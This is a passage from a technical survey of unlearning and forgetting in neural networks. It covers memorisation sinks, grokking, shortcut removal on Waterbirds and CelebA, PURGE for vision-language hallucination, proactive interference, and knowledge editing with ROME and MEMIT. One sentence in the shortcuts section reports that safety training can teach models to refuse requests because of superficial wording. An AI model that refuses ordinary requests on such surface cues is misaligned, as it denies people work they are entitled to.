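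In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that memorised text is hard to remove after training because ordinary training stores it in the same units that handle language in general. They trained a small model on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times. When they switched off the units most responsible for the repeated stories, the model became worse at predicting new stories. Removing memorised strings of random tokens did less damage, probably because they have little in common with ordinary language.

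Ghosal and colleagues found that an obvious solution made the model worse in two ways. They let repeated text change only a reserved group of units and let all other text change only the remaining, general units. The general units learned nothing from the repeated stories, and they came to rely on the reserved units, so switching those off did further harm.

Memorisation sinks let a model's general units learn from all the training data. In a small model, 70% of the units in certain layers were general units, which were always active, and the other 30% formed a reserved pool. Each passage had an identifying number that switched on the same part of the pool whenever the passage appeared. Training on other passages tends to overwrite what the general units have memorised about a passage, but it disturbs the reserved units less because they are active less often. Details of the passage therefore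 build up in the pool, which developers can switch off after training.

An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. When a model with sinks had its pool switched off, its loss on these stories rose to about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the pool closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, and at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

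The models therefore kept the general benefit of repetition while losing some of the exact wording. But Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than how often the models recited text, so their results are hard to compare with those of the curvature edit. They also did not test arithmetic, factual recall, or whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories.

The method also has to be in place before training begins, and it has to identify repeated passages. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifying number, but much less well when 50% did.

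### Grokking

Some networks move from memorising to generalising without being edited. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) traces the discovery of this delayed generalisation, called grokking, to 2022 work by Alethea Power and colleagues on tasks such as modular arithmetic, which works like a clock (on a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). A network first memorises the sums in its training data but fails on others. Much later, after further training on the same sums, it quickly becomes almost perfect on the others too.

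Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that two solutions compete in the network, memorisation and a general rule. Memorising takes more capacity with each added example, while the rule can produce every answer with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours the rule. This would also explain "ungrokking", in which a network loses the rule after retraining on a much smaller dataset.

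But weight decay may not be the whole explanation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) notes that networks can grok without it, and reports that their ability to generalise can collapse after very long training without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that two competing accounts of how weight size affects grokking are each partly right.

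A network also does not have to memorise before it can generalise. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that a simple linear model with weight decay can grok, meaning that it generalises long after it has fit the training data, and that different training settings can lengthen or eliminate this delay.

Grokking may make later forgetting easier. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) compared versions of a CIFAR-10 image classifier from before and after it grokked. They tried to make both versions forget 15% of the training images in two of the ten classes. One method they used, SCRUB, trains a network to keep its old answers on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set.

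| Accuracy, before → after forgetting with SCRUB | Version from before grokking | Version from after grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 86.3% → 85.4% | 100% → 79.5% |
| Retain set | 79.3% → 78.5% | 100% → 89.7% |
| New images | 73.7% → 73.1% | 80.7% → 81.9% |

The earlier version hardly forgot anything. The grokked version lost much more on the forget set. It also lost about ten points on the retain set, but did slightly better on new images. The extra training on the retain set may explain that gain.

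Liang and Li attribute the difference to how the two versions store information. Before grokking, the gradients for the forget set and the retain set pointed in almost the same direction, so any step that changed the model's outputs on one set would also change them on the other. The similarity between the gradients was 0.999 before grokking, where 1 means identical, and 0.426 after.

The benefit has limits. The grokked version took five to six times as much training as the earlier version. In a simpler network, SCRUB reduced accuracy on new images from 64.9% to 27.9% even after grokking. An attack that predicts whether an image was in the training data was right 61% of the time on the grokked classifier's forgotten images, compared with 68% for the earlier version and 50% for random guessing.

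The evidence from language models is weaker because Liang and Li's model never grokked as a whole. They instead labelled individual examples "locally grokked" if the loss on them barely improved after the first 20 of 100 passes through the data. The model forgot these examples more easily, but this may be because they were easier to learn. Liang and Li present grokking as a way to study what makes forgetting easier and do not recommend such long training in practice.

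### Rare examples

The strongest argument against removing memorised examples is that some of them are useful. Suppose a dataset contains one photograph of a hairless cat, correctly labelled "cat". If nothing else in the data resembles it, a network can learn its label only by memorising the photograph. This will help if more hairless cats turn up later, but not if the picture is a one-off. Feldman argues that a single example is often not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to get the best results.

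His mathematical model divides the data into groups, such as hairless cats photographed indoors. If α is the share of all data that belongs to a group, then the expected share of a group that appears exactly once among n training examples is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over the possible values of α. Each such example that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ to its expected error on new data.

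Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which raises its error by about

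0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

That is seven percentage points on top of the 15% error of the best possible learner.

The argument applies only when the label is probably right. If a cat labelled "chair" looks like thousands of correctly labelled cats, the network can learn the right label from those, and memorising "chair" may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how well such proofs carry over to typical datasets.

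However, experiments support the main idea. Feldman and Zhang retrained networks without the 32% of ImageNet images that had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of images at random. Zheng (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found the same pattern in three language tasks.

In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that made a network much more likely to classify a particular new image correctly. Removing these training images lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 new images they had helped with fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all the overall loss. Some of the training images were near-duplicates of the new images they helped with, or came from the same series of photographs, which exaggerates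 the benefit of memorising, but most were only similar.

The goal of untraining is to match a network retrained without the images, so even perfect untraining would cause the same losses as in these experiments.

Memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of their features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately.

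### What pruned networks lose

Pruning deletes some of a network's weights, usually so that it needs less memory and computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several pruning levels. Removing 90% of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change in 637 of the 1,000 classes. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

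Pruning changed the networks' most common answer for about 10% of the test images. These images were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine a sample of affected and unaffected images. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected images. In a dataset of faces, the affected images more often showed people with uncommon attributes.

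But the people in the study judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent loss was only disagreement with bad labels. Pruning was not designed to remove memorisation, and a more precise method might do less harm. The curvature edit was designed for that purpose, but it also damaged uncommon facts most.

Average accuracy can hide losses on rare cases. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, draw this conclusion from medical images, where the rare cases may be serious diseases.

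### When forgetting examples helps

Forgetting an example is most likely to improve generalisation when its label is wrong and the model can learn the right answer from the rest of the data. The image classifier with random labels met both conditions, and its accuracy rose. Forgetting the hairless cat would probably make a network worse. Forgetting the exact wording of a repeated story may not change performance, if the model keeps what it learned about language from the story. The benefit is then privacy or protection against copying, and the forgetting succeeds if performance does not fall.

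Protecting privacy can make a model less accurate. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence a model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. In experiments that Feldman cites, this lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He expects accuracy to fall more for groups with few examples in the training data. A person who asks a developer to remove their data may therefore make the model slightly worse for others like them, though the request may still be justified.

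A developer cannot tell from the memorisation score which examples are safe to forget, because the mislabelled cat and the hairless cat may both score close to 1. *SoK* (2023) points out that they differ in their effect on other examples. Estimating this effect takes thousands of training runs, so it may be cheaper to have people check the labels of high-scoring examples.

The score also misses shortcuts, such as relying on water to recognise ducks. The model learns the same shortcut from many photographs, so leaving out any one changes almost nothing, and all of them can score near zero.

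## Removing shortcuts

Removing a shortcut should break the link between the cue and the answer but leave the network able to recognise both. If a network relies on water to identify ducks, deleting every photograph of a duck on a pond would stop this, but it would also remove most of what the network has learned about ducks. The network should not forget water either, because it may need to recognise water for other reasons.

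### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created a standard test of this problem, the Waterbirds dataset. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, and a network has to tell land birds from water birds. The training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
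| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these images. A network that ignored the bird and used only the background would therefore get 95% of them right, and all the mismatched ones wrong. To expose this, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

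The background-only network would have a worst-group accuracy of zero. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% on new images, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network has to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the misleading cue, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

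*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that networks which fail on mismatched birds have learned what the birds look like almost as well as they could, but give the background too much weight. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained on no mismatched images improved from 38.4% to 94%.

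These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without this pretraining. The exception was a dataset of cars and trucks in which a simple handwritten digit at the top of each image predicted the label perfectly. The network then learned much less about the vehicles, so removing the shortcut would have left it with little information for telling them apart.

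### Two older remedies

Sagawa and colleagues used a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. GroupDRO instead minimises

max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. At each stage, the network has to improve on the group it currently handles worst.

On CelebA, this made no difference at first. The network was large enough to fit every training image, including the rare ones of blond men, so its training loss was close to zero in every group and GroupDRO had nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues then greatly strengthened the penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds.

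With ordinary training, the same strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. The likely reason is that a network can use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions. If it can no longer memorise them, it relies on the shortcut for them too. A developer who removes memorised examples without dealing with the shortcut could therefore make a model less reliable on unusual cases.

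Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining, a remedy that takes less compute. A network's last layer converts its features, the numbers that earlier layers calculate from an image, into an answer. Kirichenko's team discarded this layer and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group. This is a partial reset, like later-layer forgetting, but the new layer learns from data in which the shortcut no longer works.

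Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, which is about as good as GroupDRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because the background in Waterbirds and the person's gender in CelebA are useful cues when they match the label.

Last-layer retraining does not always remove a network's reliance on shortcuts completely. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the method's accuracy fell substantially on a dataset of coloured digits when the make-up of the rare group changed between training and testing.

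### Unlearning backgrounds with PURGE

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies unlearning to models that answer questions about images. These models often hallucinate objects that are not in the picture. One cause is that objects tend to appear in the same surroundings. For example, a model may answer "yes" when asked whether a photograph of open water contains a boat, because boats and water often appeared together in its training data.

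The method, PURGE, needs a retain set that shows evidence of the object and a forget set that exposes the model's reliance on the surroundings. The researchers built these sets from a large collection of everyday photographs in three ways:

- PURGE-D edits the pixels. For the retain set, it masks everything except the boat. For the forget set, it masks only the boat.
- PURGE-H uses the model's own mistakes. The researchers ask whether there is a boat in the original photograph, then ask again about a copy from which an editing program has removed the boat. Correct answers go into the retain set and wrong ones into the forget set.
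- PURGE-M sorts unedited photographs. GPT-4 suggests nine things that often appear with boats, and a detection program scores how clearly each one appears in every photograph. The researchers choose the cue that most misleads the model, such as water. Boats without water go into the retain set, and water without boats goes into the forget set.

Each version trained on about 8,000 retain examples and 8,000 forget examples for five passes. Training minimised the usual sum of a retain loss and a forget loss. For PURGE-M, the forget loss made the model less likely to answer "yes" when shown water without a boat. The researchers tried several forget losses, and NPO generally worked best.

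PURGE freezes the part of the model that turns an image into features. It trains only small additions to the language part and, where the model has one, the connector that passes image features to the language part. This changes how the model uses its features for water without changing the features themselves, which suits a method meant to break a link without erasing the cue.

The table gives the results of PURGE-M with NPO for two models released in the year or so before the experiments.

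| Measure | Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention an absent object | 32.4% → 9.6% | 36.2% → 20.7% |
| Mentioned objects that are absent | 19.3% → 4.3% | 21.2% → 14.2% |
| Accuracy on questions with misleading cues (MM-SpuBench) | 73.8% → 88.7% | 60.1% → 64.3% |
| Accuracy when the cue is present but the object is not | 46% → 63% | 47% → 58% |

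The gains for Qwen3-VL are large. Qwen3.5 has no separate connector, which probably explains some of the difference between the models. When Qwen3-VL's connector was left frozen, 20.2% of its captions still mentioned an absent object.

The last row of the table is less encouraging because Qwen3-VL still answered wrongly for 37% of photographs such as water without a boat. PURGE-M targets exactly this pattern, and the researchers drew the photographs from the same collection as the training examples. In a separate test on photographs of this kind, the rate of false "yes" answers fell further, from 56% to about 20%.

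The main results also come from single training runs. Three runs of Qwen3-VL with half as many training examples produced similar scores on the misleading-cue questions, but they averaged only 78.7%, ten points below the main result. A separate detector confirmed that the automatic editing had removed the object from only 80% of the edited photographs in PURGE-H.

PURGE caused few new mistakes on questions like those used in training. On 4,000 questions about which objects were present, PURGE-M corrected 940 wrong answers from an older model, LLaVA-1.6, and introduced only 12 new mistakes. These mostly involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, which the surroundings can help identify. Because the questions closely resembled the training ones, the results are weak evidence about whether PURGE-M damaged unrelated abilities.

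It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from forgetting itself. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", making "yes" less likely for water without a boat makes "no" more likely, and ordinary training on the correct answer would do the same. The researchers made a similar comparison on Waterbirds, using an image model called CLIP. Unlearning with PURGE-M was only slightly better at breaking the shortcut, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 77.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds. It was much better at preserving the model's other abilities, with an average accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 81.3% for fine-tuning.

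### Hitting the wrong target

PURGE is designed to separate the object from its surroundings because a forget set that contains both can make a model forget the wrong one. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data with strong shortcuts and then tried to make them forget a whole class, such as water birds. A standard method based on gradient ascent weakened the shortcut instead of removing the class. The classifier became better at recognising water birds on land, and the background became harder to read from its features.

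In one test, 99.5% of the water birds appeared on water. After the same kind of unlearning, the classifier still recognised 35% of water birds, while a model retrained without the class recognised none.

Kwon and colleagues' own method first separates the birds that the classifier seems to recognise by their backgrounds from those it recognises by their bodies. To do this, it nudges the weights and measures how much the loss on each image rises. The loss rises little for typical birds on matching backgrounds and often much more for birds on mismatched ones. The method then updates different weights for each group. It reduced recognition of water birds to 7%.

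The experiment shows that choosing a forget set does not determine which features of that data a model will forget. Forgetting might weaken a shortcut by accident, which a developer who wants it removed may welcome, but deliberately trying to remove a shortcut could equally damage the model's knowledge of the object.

### Concepts in written reviews

Shortcuts in text can be more abstract than the background of an image. If most of the food reviews in a training set are positive, a classifier may treat any mention of food as a sign that a review is positive. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such shortcuts from classifiers built on small language models.

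GPT-4o first labelled each review with a concept, such as food. The researchers froze the language model and trained a small network, the content extractor, to rewrite the numbers that represent each review. They trained it towards two competing goals: a classifier should do no better than chance at identifying the concept from the rewritten numbers, but another network should still be able to reconstruct the original numbers. The second goal prevents the extractor from hiding the concept by discarding all the information. A further network then brought the original representation closer to the rewritten one, and the researchers trained the sentiment classifier on the result.

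A RoBERTa-based classifier's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.5% on film reviews in which concepts no longer predicted sentiment, and from 89.3% to 91.5% on business reviews. Without the reconstruction step, accuracy on the business reviews fell to 79.8%, so the gain there depended on preserving the rest of the content.

CURE also raised accuracy slightly on film reviews with the original bias, from 88.5% to 89.7%, which suggests that its extra layers may have helped in ways unrelated to the shortcut. Because the language model stays frozen, it keeps any information it had about the concept. CURE suppresses that information by filtering it out before the answer, rather than removing it from the model. Kocak and colleagues can also reverse the filter to strengthen a shortcut, which may be useful if a model will only face data with the same bias.

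Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights of the language model directly. They subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it and split the difference into components:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each σ gives the size of a component. The method keeps the largest 5–20% of the components and deletes the rest. The hope is that fine-tuning stores the main task in the large components and shortcuts in the small ones. Across three models and four datasets, deleting the small components reduced the accuracy gap between groups with and without a helpful shortcut by 23–68%, and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

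The edit needs no retraining and no labels for the shortcut, but Sun and Troitskii chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap, which does require labels. They also accept that some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. That would undo a shortcut learned in fine-tuning, but not one the model already had.

Safety training can also create shortcuts. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that models can learn to refuse requests because of superficial wording, and that unlearning harmful knowledge instead reduced this problem.

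### Amplifying what remains

Good worst-group accuracy shows that a shortcut is not causing many mistakes now, but the link the model learned may still be there. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, look for what remains of that link and amplify it.

The test uses the features that a network passes to its last layer. For CelebA, it works as follows:

1. Take the blond faces and average the features separately for men and women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the features that represents gender among blond people. Do the same for the other faces.
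2. Remove half of any part of this direction that simply separates blond from non-blond faces. Ignore directions that do not separate men from women clearly, or that rest on too few examples.
3. For each new image, exaggerate its position along the direction for its class, and give the altered features to the network's original last layer.

If h is the list of features, μ is the average for the image's class and u is the direction, with length 1, the altered features are

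h′ = h + β · [u · (h − μ)] · u

At Lu and Ji's usual setting of β = 2, an image half a unit from the class average along u moves to one and a half units away. This should barely affect the network's predictions if the last layer no longer links gender to hair colour. If the link remains, worst-group accuracy should fall and the network should make more of the mistakes expected from relying on the shortcut.

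Lu and Ji tested GroupDRO, last-layer retraining and four unlearning methods. The unlearning methods originally forget chosen examples or classes, but Lu and Ji adapted them to make the cue unpredictable from the features within each class while keeping the network good at its task. NegGrad+ uses gradient ascent, and SCRUB is the method that Liang and Li used in their grokking experiments. SalUn changes only the weights most relevant to the target, and SSD shrinks the weights most important to it. Lu and Ji also compared an ordinary network and one retrained on balanced data. They included a third dataset of small and big dogs photographed indoors and outdoors.

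| Worst-group accuracy, before → after amplification | Waterbirds | CelebA | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Retraining on balanced data | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| GroupDRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ (adapted) | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
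| SCRUB (adapted) | 28.3% → 8.4% | 57.2% → 24.4% | 55.8% → 10.0% |
| SalUn (adapted) | 20.6% → 7.8% | 82.8% → 53.9% | 68.0% → 23.6% |
| SSD (adapted) | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

On CelebA, the network treated with SSD looked as good as the one retrained on balanced data until Lu and Ji amplified the cue. It then lost 47.8 points, while the retrained network lost 2.7. Amplifying random directions changed average worst-group accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on any dataset, so disturbing the features in general does not explain the large falls.

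GroupDRO and last-layer retraining usually started higher than the unlearning methods and lost less, but both still lost more than 20 points on CelebA. In another test, Lu and Ji added date stamps to many training images of melanoma, a skin cancer, so that the stamp became a shortcut. Last-layer retraining then lost 31.8 points, compared with 17.9 for SSD.

Lu and Ji also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the cue from the features. On Waterbirds, a probe identified the background within each class of bird 85.0% of the time in the ordinary network, and 84.6% on average after the older remedies or unlearning. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. Last-layer retraining could not have made a difference, because it leaves the features unchanged. But the four unlearning methods were meant to make the cue harder to read, and they failed at that purpose.

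A readable cue is a problem only if the last layer still uses it to choose the answer, because the aim was never to make a network unable to tell land from water. Lu and Ji retrained only the last layer of the NegGrad+ networks, on both normal and amplified features. The amplified cue then caused little or no harm, although the features still contained it. But on CelebA, worst-group accuracy on normal images fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

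### How far to trust the restoration test

The result depends on how much Lu and Ji exaggerate the cue. On CelebA, the average loss across the older remedies and unlearning methods was 4.2 points with β at 0.25 and 32.2 points with β at 2. Ordinary photographs may never exaggerate a cue that much, so a large loss shows that a link survives but doesn't show that it will cause errors in normal use.

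The second step of the test, removing everything that separates blond from non-blond faces, matters even more. Lu and Ji found an average loss on CelebA of 38.7 points without this step and 1.9 points with it. One could object that the test mostly works by pushing images directly towards the wrong hair colour, which would confuse any network. But a link between gender and hair colour may itself be an overlap between their two directions, in which case removing all of it would also remove what the test is meant to detect.

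Lu and Ji's other measurements support the second reading. When they amplified the hair-colour direction itself, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 24.0 points, but the mistakes that the shortcut predicts rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 17.6 points in the usual test. The usual test therefore seems to revive the shortcut in particular, though the size of the effect depends on a setting with no obviously correct value.

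The Waterbirds results deserve less weight than the others. Lu and Ji's ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of only 11.8%, compared with 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues' and 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues', so Lu and Ji's training may have been poorly suited to this dataset. The unlearning methods were also new adaptations, and improved versions might perform better.

A small loss does not prove that a shortcut is gone either, because the test checks only for a single direction in the features just before the last layer. The link might survive in a more complicated form or in earlier layers. Lu and Ji tested only image classifiers, and nobody appears to have run such a test on PURGE. PURGE leaves the image features frozen, so the cue itself remains available. Brief retraining is another way to look for a surviving link.

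### Knowing which shortcut to remove

The biggest practical obstacle is that someone has to know what the shortcut is. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs labels only for a small set, and the restoration test needs them for the images it uses to find the direction. PURGE-M finds cues automatically, but only visible ones that GPT-4 suggests and a detector can recognise.

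Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. A network that relies on a shortcut should fail mostly where the shortcut fails. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, the method reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it still used group labels to choose its settings. It may also give more weight to mislabelled images, which a network gets wrong for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

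Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the answer equally well in several environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that nobody has to label the shortcut, but that the developer must divide the data into environments where the shortcut's strength differs. Photographs of ducks from several parks would help only if ducks stood on grass more often in some parks than in others.

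Newer methods reduce the work further. Li, Liu and Ren (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, found that examples influenced by a shortcut tend to be more scattered in a network's features, and used this to improve worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points over ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that finds shortcuts in text classifiers and writes them as readable rules, which a person can check before using them as group labels. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and have a second model rewrite each input with a different value of the cue, then average the answers. This came close to fine-tuning on balanced data, but someone still has to name the cue.

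Such methods are hardest to use when data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several remedies for image classifiers with little data and very few mismatched examples. An automatic labelling tool struggled to find the small groups of mismatched examples, and there were too few of these examples to choose each method's settings reliably. The most consistent method added edited copies of the training images to break the false pattern.

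These difficulties often occur together in medical images. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in the scans. Until someone noticed the tokens, nobody could have grouped the X-rays by them, and worst-group accuracy across other groups, such as men and women, might have looked good.

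## Replacing outdated knowledge and habits

Outdated knowledge differs from a shortcut in that it was once correct. Text collected over many years names Donald Trump as the US president, then Joe Biden, then Trump again, and many of these sentences carry no date. A language model trained on this text may give the old answer if most of the text about the presidency comes from an earlier period, or if a question resembles older text. Models can also repeat outdated norms, such as a medical guideline that doctors have since revised.

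The model should keep the old fact so that it can still answer questions about who was president in 2022, but it has to stop using that fact for questions about the present. It also has to change the answers that depend on the fact, such as who is vice-president, without changing facts that merely mention the same person.

### When earlier values get in the way

An old memory can disrupt a newer one even when the newer one is easy to find. This effect is called proactive interference, and Epp and colleagues had studied it in mice. Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for it in *Unable to Forget*. Each model read a list that kept assigning new words to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". Each category received between 3 and 400 words, with the categories mixed together. The model then had to give the latest word for every category.

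Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates, the largest models were still fairly accurate, but all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to about zero. The length of the text does not explain the drop, because with the list kept at the same length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when tracking two categories but less than 5% of the time when tracking all 46. Many wrong answers were earlier words from the same category.

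Telling the models to forget the earlier words barely helped. Accuracy rose by less than ten points at 100 updates, and the errors clustered around the words just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a made-up question and answer, which made the earlier updates look like a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then handled 150 updates as well as it had handled 30 to 45 before. But this method sets aside all the earlier information, including whatever is still true.

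*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) repeated the test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Average accuracy on the latest word fell from 94% with three words per category to 3% with 300. Over the whole range, every model recalled the first word better than the latest. But the models differed greatly. On a combined score for recalling the latest word, with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170, GPT-5 reached 99 and o1 reached 22. A model can therefore largely avoid the problem, and newer models may do better still.

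These tests use text in the prompt, which a model reads without changing its weights, so they don't measure how old and new facts compete inside the weights.

In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) trained a small network to detect when a new entry in the model's working memory replaces an old one, and to give each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each entry's weight by r⁵ before the model divides its attention among the entries. An entry with a score of 0.01 keeps one ten-billionth of its original weight, so the method suppresses it without deleting it. Accuracy was 99.5% with five updates and 97.0% with ten. A version that only weakened entries with age stayed below 18%, which suggests that the method has to identify which entries are out of date. But the model had just 793,000 parameters, and without the method it also stayed below 18%. This was a weak baseline,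 because large models handle a few updates almost perfectly.

### Three ways to change a fact in the weights

Suppose a developer in early 2021 wants a model to name Biden as president instead of Trump. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the new answer. This makes "Trump" a less likely reply to the training questions, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, but the model may still answer "Trump" when the question is worded differently.

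Knowledge editing is meant to be more precise. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, find layers that help link a subject to a fact about it, then change weights there so that, for example, "president of the United States" leads to "Biden". ROME changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT can change thousands at once.

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, proposed weakening the old fact before teaching the new one. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the old answer, "Trump", to see how the weights move. The method then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

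θ′ = θ − λ(θ_old − θ)

Here θ is the original weights, θ_old is the weights after extra training on the old fact, and λ controls the strength of forgetting. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model with weights θ′ on "Biden".

Ni and colleagues compared the methods on two large sets of facts, ZsRE and CounterFact, using Llama 2 7B. They checked whether the model gave the new answer, still gave it when the question was reworded, and left its answers to unrelated questions unchanged. In the presidential example, the model should still associate the catchphrase "You're fired!" with Trump.

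| Method | ZsRE: new answer | ZsRE: reworded question | ZsRE: unrelated answers unchanged | CounterFact: new answer | CounterFact: reworded question | CounterFact: unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 43.7% | 43.2% | – | 18.5% | 17.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 81.0% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 66.0% | 44.1% | 28.3% |
| ROME | 43.7% | 42.7% | 93.1% | 18.4% | 17.2% | 93.6% |
| MEMIT | 83.6% | 79.1% | 70.5% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 21.9% |
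| Forgetting first | 84.7% | 81.5% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 45.6% | 28.4% |

Models learned the new facts best when they forgot the old ones first, and on ZsRE this helped most with reworded questions. ROME preserved unrelated answers mainly because it changed almost nothing. On CounterFact, each of the other methods altered more than 70% of the unrelated answers, which is a serious side effect of correcting a fact.

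The advantage of forgetting first was inconsistent. With another model, BLOOM 7B, it raised accuracy on the new ZsRE facts only from 44.6% to 44.8%, although it preserved more unrelated answers (69.3% against 63.7%). Forgetting first also took about twice as long as fine-tuning, which was not given the extra time to train on the new facts, so some of the gain may come from more training.

Individual cases also cast doubt on the explanation. Asked which artist created *Call the Doctor*, the model first gave the old answer, "Riders in the Sky". After the forgetting step it said "Doctor Who", and after the final step it gave the new answer, "The X-Files". In another case, it still gave the old answer after the forgetting step but learned the new one anyway. In a third, it was supposed to change a footballer's position from midfielder to winger but ended up answering goalkeeper.

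The updates were artificial too. Ni and colleagues used false facts as the new ones, so that the model could not already know them, and first trained it on the old facts for three passes. The method therefore had a clear, recently strengthened memory to subtract. Memories are messier in a model that has read about several presidents over decades of news.

### Facts that depend on the change

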